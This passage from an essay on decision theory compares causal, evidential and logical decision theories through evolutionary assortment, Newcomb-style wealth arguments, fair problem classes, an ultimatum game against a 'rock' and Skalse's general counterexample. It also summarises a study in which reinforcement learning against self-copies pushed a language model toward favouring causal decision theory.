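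Hamilton sometimes described the rule as if each animal counted part of its partner's payoff as its own. Skyrms uses clones to show that this can give wrong answers. In his example, two defectors get 2 each, two cooperators get 3 each, and in a mixed pair the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Clones are fully related, so each would count all of its partner's payoff. The totals would be 4 for two defectors, 6 for two cooperators and 8 for a mixed pair, which suggests that selection should preserve both strategies. But clones never form mixed pairs, so cooperators always get 3, defectors always get 2, and cooperation takes over. The correct adjustment depends on how much more often each strategy meets its own kind, and on how much that changes its payoff.

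### Why the two thresholds of one fifth differ

The LDT agents' rule for cooperating also has a threshold of 1/5, but on *x* instead of *s*. Under both rules, a cooperator gives up 1 point, which is worthwhile if cooperating comes with an increase of more than 1/5 in the chance of a cooperative partner. The two rules compare different situations to find that increase.

| | LDT agent's choice under random matching | Selection between types |
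|---|---|---|
| **What it compares** | All LDT agents cooperating, and all of them defecting | Cooperators and defectors in one population |
| **Chance of a cooperative partner** | *x*, against 0 | *s* + (1 − *s*)*x*, against (1 − *s*)*x* |
| **Difference** | *x* | *s* |
| **Favors cooperating when** | *x* > 1/5 | *s* > 1/5 |

An LDT agent considers what would happen if all agents of its type acted differently, but whether its type leaves more offspring depends on how well it does compared with types that already act differently. In the 99-to-1 population, *x* is 0.99 and *s* is 0, so the LDT agents are right that they would lose by all defecting, but their share of the population still shrinks.

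With some assortment, an LDT agent meets its own type with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*x* and cooperates when this is above 1/5. If *s* is 0.1, LDT agents cooperate until their share falls to 1/9. While they cooperate, the causal agents outscore them by only half a point, but the LDT share still declines toward 1/9. If *s* is above 1/5, LDT agents cooperate no matter how rare they are, outscore the causal agents and take over the population.

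### Does evolution follow evidential decision theory?

The assortment calculation uses the chance of meeting a cooperative partner given what the agent itself does, as an evidential agent would. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the same kind of calculation in *The Logic of Decision*. Skyrms argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that Jeffrey's framework is the correct one for evolution when encounters are correlated. A biologist can use the same proportions of partners to calculate every strategy's success if animals pair at random, but otherwise must use the proportions that each strategy actually meets.

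This correspondence with EDT is between two formulas, and the probabilities that go into them can differ, so it doesn't necessarily support EDT. In the 99-to-1 population, cooperators and defectors both meet cooperators 99% of the time, so the biologist expects a defector to average 5.95. An evidential agent that knows it is one of the 99%, and that its choice will match theirs, expects 1 from defecting. The biologist's figures match those of the evidential agent discussed earlier, which was unsure of its own type and took its choice as evidence of that type.

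Selection also acts on correlations between behavior and payoff, whether or not the behavior causes the payoff. In Topper's example, where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, smokers have an average payoff of −60 and non-smokers −26. If these payoffs determined how many children people had, smoking would become rarer along with the gene, even though no smoker would have gained by quitting.

Skyrms says that in evolutionary game theory "the real players are the strategies", because strategies persist while individuals come and go. This resembles the case for judging a decision theory by everyone who follows it. But selection depends on how a type's average payoff compares with other types' averages, not on what the type would have earned by acting differently. Under random matching, this comparison favors the same choice as the per-agent standard, because a single LDT agent that switched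 to defecting would get what causal agents already get.

### Agents that weigh two standards

Evolution can also act on agents' preferences and leave the agents to choose their own strategies. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) asked which preferences would survive if agents could not see each other's. Each agent in their model knows how common each type of agent is and plays the best reply according to its own preferences. Evolution then favors the preferences that bring the highest material payoffs.

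The preferences that survive combine two aims. Let π(*a*, *b*) be the material payoff of an agent that plays *a* against a partner that plays *b*. An agent of the kind that Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* maximizes

(1 − κ) × π(*a*, *b*) + κ × π(*a*, *a*)

The first payoff is what the agent gets, and the second is what it would get if its partner acted as it does. The weight κ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the agent's degree of morality. When κ is 0, the agent holds its partner's choice fixed and does what is best for itself, which is the per-agent standard. When κ is 1, it does what would be best if everyone did it, as Roemer's Kantians do, which is the whole-population standard.

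In the running example, a homo moralis facing a cooperator values cooperating at 5 and defecting at 6(1 − κ) + κ, which equals 6 − 5κ. Facing a defector, it values cooperating at 5κ and defecting at 1. It therefore cooperates with either partner when κ is above 1/5.

Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the level of assortment, measured when one of the two types is very rare. Suppose nearly everyone plays *b* and a few mutants play *a*. With assortment *s*, a mutant meets another mutant with probability *s* and a member of the majority otherwise, so it averages

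(1 − *s*) × π(*a*, *b*) + *s* × π(*a*, *a*)

A homo moralis with κ equal to *s* already maximizes this. If the majority has those preferences, it plays the strategy that would be best for a mutant, so no mutant can do better. Under random matching, *s* is 0, so the stable agents are purely selfish.

The LDT agents in the running example can be described with the same formula. If they all choose *a* while the causal agents defect, an LDT agent averages

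(1 − *x*) × π(*a*, defect) + *x* × π(*a*, *a*)

An LDT agent chooses like a homo moralis facing a defector. It gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does, and that weight equals its type's share of the population. In the 99-to-1 population, the weight is 0.99, but the stable weight is 0. With assortment *s*, the weight becomes *s* + (1 − *s*)*x*, where *x* is the LDT agents' share. This is close to the stable weight, *s*, only while LDT agents are rare. The weight rises as they multiply, and causal agents can eventually exploit them unless *s* is above 1/5.

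Homo moralis resembles an LDT agent but reasons differently. It holds its partner's strategy fixed, as a causal agent does, and cooperates because it puts some value on doing what would be best if others did the same. The prisoner's dilemma also can't show which weight above 1/5 is stable, because agents with any κ in that range act alike in it. If *s* is 1/2, for example, a homo moralis with κ at 1/2 earns no more than a full Kantian. Alger and Weibull's result guarantees stability only against types that would behave differently.

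### Training a language model on copies of itself

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) reproduced the defectors' lead in the training of a language model. The researchers gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 32 versions of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In most versions, two cooperators got 1 each, two defectors got 0, and a defector got 2 from a cooperator, who lost 1. At each training step, the model answered each version sixteen times, and the researchers scored every answer by its average result against the other fifteen. They then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If 90% of the answers were to cooperate, a cooperating answer would score about 0.8 and a defecting one about 1.8, so training pushed the model toward defecting. After 70 steps, the model was 3.4 times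 as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers caution that they used a very simple setting, designed to make the effect easy to observe, and have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training.

The model's average reward fell during training, and one commenter took this as a sign that the method was badly broken. The researchers replied that the method improves each answer against the current set of other answers, and that the trained model would beat the original against the same opponent. They cited a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that a broad class of learning methods can settle only on choices characteristic of CDT in such problems. Rewarding raw scores would also push toward defection,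 but with more noise, so subtracting the group's average did not cause the drop.

Changing who plays whom could reverse the outcome. One commenter suggested generating many slightly different models, letting each play only against exact copies of itself, and keeping those with the highest scores. This amounts to setting *s* to 1, so cooperators would score 1 and defectors 0.

Another commenter imagined many separate populations, with the most successful ones displacing the rest, and asked whether competition between populations would outweigh competition within them. Hamilton's rule answers this for a single generation. Suppose there are two populations of equal size, one with 90% unconditional cooperators and the other with 10%, and each agent meets only members of its own population. With the payoffs of the running example, the cooperators' share falls from 90% to 88% in one population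 and from 10% to 3.6% in the other. Yet their share of all agents rises from 50% to 68%, because the mostly cooperative population grows much faster. A cooperator's partner cooperates 82% of the time and a defector's partner 18% of the time, so *s* is 0.64, well above the 1/5 that Hamilton's rule requires. If the two populations stay separate, defectors will eventually take over both. The cooperators' gains can last only if new populations keep forming in which cooperators again mostly meet each other.

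## Whether any decision theory can win every fair test

In Newcomb's problem, agents that take one box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000. Supporters of EDT and LDT often count this in their theories' favor. But in the 99-to-1 population, the causal agents average 5.95 and the LDT agents 4.95. So anyone who judges decision theories by what their followers earn has to explain which problems count.

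### Riches reserved for the irrational

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), recalled that one-boxers liked to taunt two-boxers such as himself with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price later spelled out the argument behind the taunt. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, gives their steps roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers.
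2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better than taking both.
4. CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that is foreseeably worse.

Evidential theorists conclude that taking one box is rational.

Lewis accepted the figures but not the conclusion. By the time a two-boxer chooses, the million is usually not there, because the predictor has reserved it for people she expects to be irrational. Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* explains this reply by comparing each agent's options. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing by taking one box. Given the same options, the two-boxer always gets $1,000 more. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, not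 the wealth it has.

Lewis thought one-boxers need not even agree that a predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever irrationality turns out to be. Suppose the predictor announces that she will leave the million only for agents she expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. If taking one box is the irrational choice, then taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, which makes it the rational choice. The same goes for taking both boxes. If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational, so she never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so the choices are not tied. Every case ends in contradiction, so there can be no such predictor.

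A causal agent can know that the choice it considers irrational would have been accompanied by a fortune, but an evidential agent can't. Lewis called the dispute a "standoff", in which one-boxers can consistently keep treating riches as a sign of rationality and two-boxers keep denying it.

### Equal opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, tries to resolve the standoff by asking when wealth is good evidence of rational choice. In one of his cases, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if an observer judged the day before that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box and leaves with $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Blue is much richer, but only because of the observer's policy, and Blue gives up $1,000 every month by leaving the other box. Wells then supposes that the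 predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan that detects a neural property common among one-boxers. He thinks this property explains their wealth just as blue eyes explain Blue's.

An LDT supporter can reply that the two properties differ, because Blue's eyes would be blue whatever Blue's decision procedure recommended, whereas the scan predicts choices only because it detects something about how the agent chooses. Ahmed raises a different objection to the appeal to opportunities in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to force an agent to choose a certain way but never has to, because the agent chooses that way unprompted. Philosophers often claim that this agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim cannot also excuse two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to make more.

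The argument from wealth can also count against EDT. Schwarz describes an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which an agent bets on a baseball game that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet on them loses less. It loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal agent bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents.

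Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. The figures illustrate the second objection. Red Sox bettors do better both among agents who hear that they will win and among agents who hear that they will lose. Yankees bettors do better overall because 90% of them hear that they will win, compared with 10% of Red Sox bettors. Ahmed thinks the only fair comparison is between agents with the same information. Schwarz replies that this standard already assumes EDT. Schwarz would instead compare only agents who face the same facts outside their control, and admits that this assumes CDT.

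Wells looked for a case in which the opportunities are equal by anyone's standard. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which it will do, and she controls a light:

- If the box contains the check and she predicted that the agent would take it for free, the light is on.
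- If the box contains the invoice and she predicted that the agent would pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, she tosses a coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to see it. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. Once an evidential agent has seen the light, its expected gains in dollars are:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay for the box** | 3,000 | −3,667 |
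| **Take it for free** | 2,667 | −4,000 |

Paying looks better in both columns. If the light is on and the agent pays, for example, the box must contain the check, because with an invoice the light would have been off. But the agent knows beforehand that people who pay lose $2,000 on average, while people who take the box for free gain $1,000. So it spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, still takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. An updateless agent would do the same, because the prediction affects only the light and nothing the agent does is connected with the coin.

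Evidential agents could match this if they could bind themselves in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that causal agents cannot bind themselves either, and still do better. Ahmed responded in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells's example could stand for any of four decision problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. According to Weatherson, the objection is that the two agents start with different evidence because each knows which theory it will follow later. Weatherson points out that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer an empty one. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT fails too.

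Weatherson's own example avoids Ahmed's objection. A player sees a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted the player's strategy, but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, Up** | 40 | 28 |
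| **Tails, Down** | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should announce "Up" on heads. On tails, an evidential player announces "Down", because the demon will have predicted this and will guess correctly, for a payoff of 44, whereas announcing "Up" would leave the demon guessing at random, for an average of 34. But a player whose announcement always reveals the coin gets only 40 on heads and averages 42 overall. A causal theory that Gallow developed recommends "Up" on tails too, so its followers always leave the demon guessing at random and average 127.

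If the payoff of 400 were instead less than 60, the evidential player would do better. But that payoff is available only on heads, where both players announce "Up", and it doesn't affect the tails decision, on which they disagree. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists cannot coherently rely on wealth, because players gain it by having adopted a theory beforehand, while under EDT an agent chooses from its current situation. He does not extend this conclusion to theories such as FDT, which evaluate a choice partly from an earlier standpoint.

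### The same question put to LDT

LDT's supporters can therefore use the argument from wealth, but they also have to answer it in the 99-to-1 population. The causal agents there meet Wells's condition, because random matching gives every agent the same 99% chance of a cooperative partner and no predictor has set anything aside for defectors. If equal opportunity makes wealth a sign of rationality, the causal agents' extra point counts in favor of CDT.

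An LDT agent can best answer, much as Lewis did, that it never had a chance of averaging 5.95, because its copies would have defected too. The causal agents had a better pair of options because so few agents reason as they do.

So each side gives the kind of answer in one problem that it rejects in the other. Both sides are still consistent, because in both problems each follows its own rule about what to hold fixed. But neither is arguing from wealth alone. Someone who judged by wealth alone would have to admire the one-boxers in the first problem and the defectors in the second.

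Lewis's proof does not rule out the LDT agents' predicament, in which they know in advance that the choice they reject goes with a higher payoff. The proof concerns what an evidential agent can expect from its own choice. In the mixed population, an agent sure that it is one of the 99% expects only 1 from defecting, and the higher payoff goes to agents of another type.

Schwarz thinks arguments from wealth always beg the question, because they depend on which agents count as facing the same choice. If wealth were a sign of rationality however agents were grouped, one could advise people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich.

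### What makes a problem fair

LDT's supporters have tried to specify which comparisons count by defining a class of fair problems. In *Fair problem class*, an online encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky last edited in 2017, a problem is fair if the agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. For example, a problem that pays $10 to anyone who chooses X and nothing to anyone who chooses Y is fair, but a problem that pays the $10 only to agents that chose X because it comes first in the alphabet is unfair.

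Prizes for following a particular theory are just as clearly unfair, since we learn as little about how to choose from them as from a prize for blue eyes. A commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, an essay about the limits of decision theories, imagines a game that pays nothing to anyone who has ever followed LDT and $100 to everyone else.

Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition if the predictor responds to what the agent would do, whatever the agent's reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every problem where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its actual and counterfactual behavior in that problem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to the word "depends". A causal theorist will say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which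 the agent can't control, and that the problem is therefore unfair. If "depends" is read evidentially, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz finds a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks FDT's defenders have tailored that reading to their theory.

Whether the 99-to-1 population is fair depends on the same word. If we hold the rest of the population fixed and insert one agent, its average payoff depends only on what it does, so the problem seems fair, and the causal agent wins it. But if the partners' choices can change along with the agent's procedure, the problem seems unfair for the same reason as the three-player game. This difficulty arises whenever some of the other players share one candidate's reasoning.

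LDT's supporters could restrict their claim to problems that treat every theory alike, such as a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of whoever is playing. But the essay's author thinks excluding games against LDT agents would be a major concession. The author argues that if playing against an LDT agent is not a fair problem, then LDT should not count as a fair agent either. An LDT agent that wants others to reason as it does can hardly call it unfair to meet one that does.

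### The rock marked 9

The essay's main example is a variation on the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Causal and evidential agents will accept $1 out of $10, because once the offer is made it is too late to get a better one. According to Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an LDT agent can consider that the proposer may have predicted its response before deciding what to offer.

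In the symmetrical version, two players each name a positive whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each gets the amount they named. Otherwise both get nothing. The players know whom they are facing.

Now put a rock with "9" painted on it in one player's place. The rock always names $9, so the other player can get $1 by naming $1, or nothing by naming more. An agent that yields will take the $1. From this the essay derives a general result about any agent X:

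1. Suppose X always yields to the rock. When X plays against its own copy, it averages at most $5, because the two can share no more than $10 and their positions are the same. In X's place, the rock would get $9 from that copy.
2. Suppose X sometimes refuses to yield. When X plays against the rock, it gets nothing whenever it refuses, so it averages less than $1. In X's place, an agent that always named $1 would get $1.

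Whichever sort of agent X is, there is some opponent against which another agent would have done better.

The proof requires only one opponent against which the rock does better than X would. One commenter objected that the rock is hardly a model of rationality, since it gets nothing against another rock. That is true, but it doesn't affect the proof.

The objection also confuses two ways of falling short. When X yields to the rock, it gets $1 and the rock gets $9, so X does much worse than its rival. But no agent in X's place could have got more than $1 from that rock, so X has nothing to regret. X fails when it plays its own copy, because it gets at most $5 and a rock in its place would have got $9. Under the standards set out earlier, comparing X with its rival gives a relative score, and comparing X with a rock in its place is a per-agent comparison. The two happen to agree in the 99-to-1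 population.

A second objection was that nobody can profit from the rock's success. If a player sent a rock to play on its behalf, or rewrote itself to behave like one, an LDT opponent would recognize the maneuver and refuse to yield. The essay agrees that only a natural rock would get the $9. But then an LDT agent facing another LDT agent would regret not having been a rock from the beginning. Supporters of LDT had hoped that an LDT agent would never have this kind of regret, since it can imitate any agent that does better. Imitation fails here because the opponent can tell why the agent is behaving like a rock.

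Suppose an LDT agent can't tell natural rocks from sent ones. It could still discourage players from sending them by yielding only some of the time. If it yields with probability *p*, a sent rock averages 9*p* dollars, while a player who comes in person and splits the money evenly gets $5. Sending a rock is a losing move when

9*p* < 5

that is, when *p* is below 5/9. An agent that yields just under 5/9 of the time removes the incentive and still gets something from the natural rocks it meets.

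Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common natural rocks are. Let *n* be their share among the agent's opponents, and suppose the others are players who will send rocks if it pays. Yielding every time brings the agent $1 from each opponent. Yielding just under 5/9 of the time brings it about

5*n*/9 + 5(1 − *n*)

which is more than $1 as long as *n* is below 9/10. The policy therefore does well in most populations. It doesn't escape the proof, however, because an agent that yields 5/9 of the time averages only about 56 cents against a natural rock, and one that always names $1 gets the full dollar.

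Agents that can read each other's code have less trouble with rocks in the prisoner's dilemma. The best reply to a program that always defects is to defect, so an agent gains nothing by being a rock. But even PrudentBot does worse against CliqueBot than another CliqueBot would. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which makes it about as unfair as an opponent could be.

Other commenters accepted the result but thought it unsurprising. One noted that for any computable procedure, somebody could build an environment that predicts its output and responds in the most damaging way. Another compared calling the rock "more rational" to calling it rational to buy a lottery ticket because it turned out to win. The comparison is not quite right, since a ticket buyer doesn't know which ticket will win and the LDT agent knows exactly whom it is facing. But the agent cannot use this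 knowledge to become the one kind of player its opponent would yield to.

### A counterexample to any theory

A defender of fair problems can still say that the rock succeeds because its opponent cares how the rock came to name $9. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues from a problem with no other player, so this defense doesn't apply.

Let XDT be any decision theory that always permits at least one option. An agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes worked out what XDT permits in this very problem. If XDT permits taking the opaque box, that box is empty, and if not, it contains $2,000. The agent knows all this. Suppose that a rival theory, YDT, recommends whichever box XDT does not. The payoffs are:

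| | XDT recommends the transparent box | XDT recommends the opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower of XDT** | $1,000 | $0 |
| **Follower of YDT** | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits either box, the opaque box is empty. YDT can then recommend the transparent box, so its followers will never do worse than XDT's and may do better. Adding an exception to XDT for this problem doesn't help, because the amended theory has its own counterexample.

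Skalse thinks it is hard to dismiss the problem as unfair. An agent can win it, since anyone can take the better box. The problem does not reward or punish anyone for following a theory, because whoever fills the boxes need not know which theory the agent follows. Causal theorists also cannot give their usual reply, since both agents face the same boxes with the same contents. The setup does not require anyone to predict the agent, only to compute what XDT recommends, which must be possible if agents can use XDT.

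If XDT is LDT, an LDT agent takes the transparent box because it reasons that the opaque box would be empty if its procedure chose that box. A causal agent that knows this takes the opaque box and gets $2,000. But CDT also faces a counterexample, in some ways a worse one, when XDT is CDT. A causal agent that is certain CDT forbids the opaque box must believe that the box holds $2,000, and CDT then requires the agent to take it.

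Skalse considers the response that the two agents face different problems. He distinguishes three kinds of equivalence between decision situations. Two situations are *physically* equivalent if the same acts lead to the same results, *experientially* equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and *epistemically* equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. Followers of XDT and YDT who know their own theories are in physically and experientially equivalent situations, but not epistemically equivalent ones, because each can predict its own choice and their choices differ. If fair comparisons require epistemic equivalence, the counterexample fails. But the comparison of one-boxers with two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, which is the best-known evidence for LDT, would then also fail when the agents know which theory they follow, since the one-boxer expects a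 full box and the two-boxer an empty one.

The other response is that XDT gives the right advice even though YDT's followers are richer. XDT's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. This is type-level reasoning, since it compares what all of XDT's followers would get under each recommendation. Skalse objects that YDT's followers do not seem to be making a mistake either when they take the $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory an agent already follows, and Skalse suspects that this is just the first response again, that the two agents face different problems.

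An LDT supporter who defends cooperation in the 99-to-1 population has the same difficulty, because it is hard to say what mistake a causal agent there makes by defecting. If the agent makes no mistake, then LDT is the right theory for agents that already follow it, and Dai's complaint that a causal agent has no reason to adopt LDT still stands.
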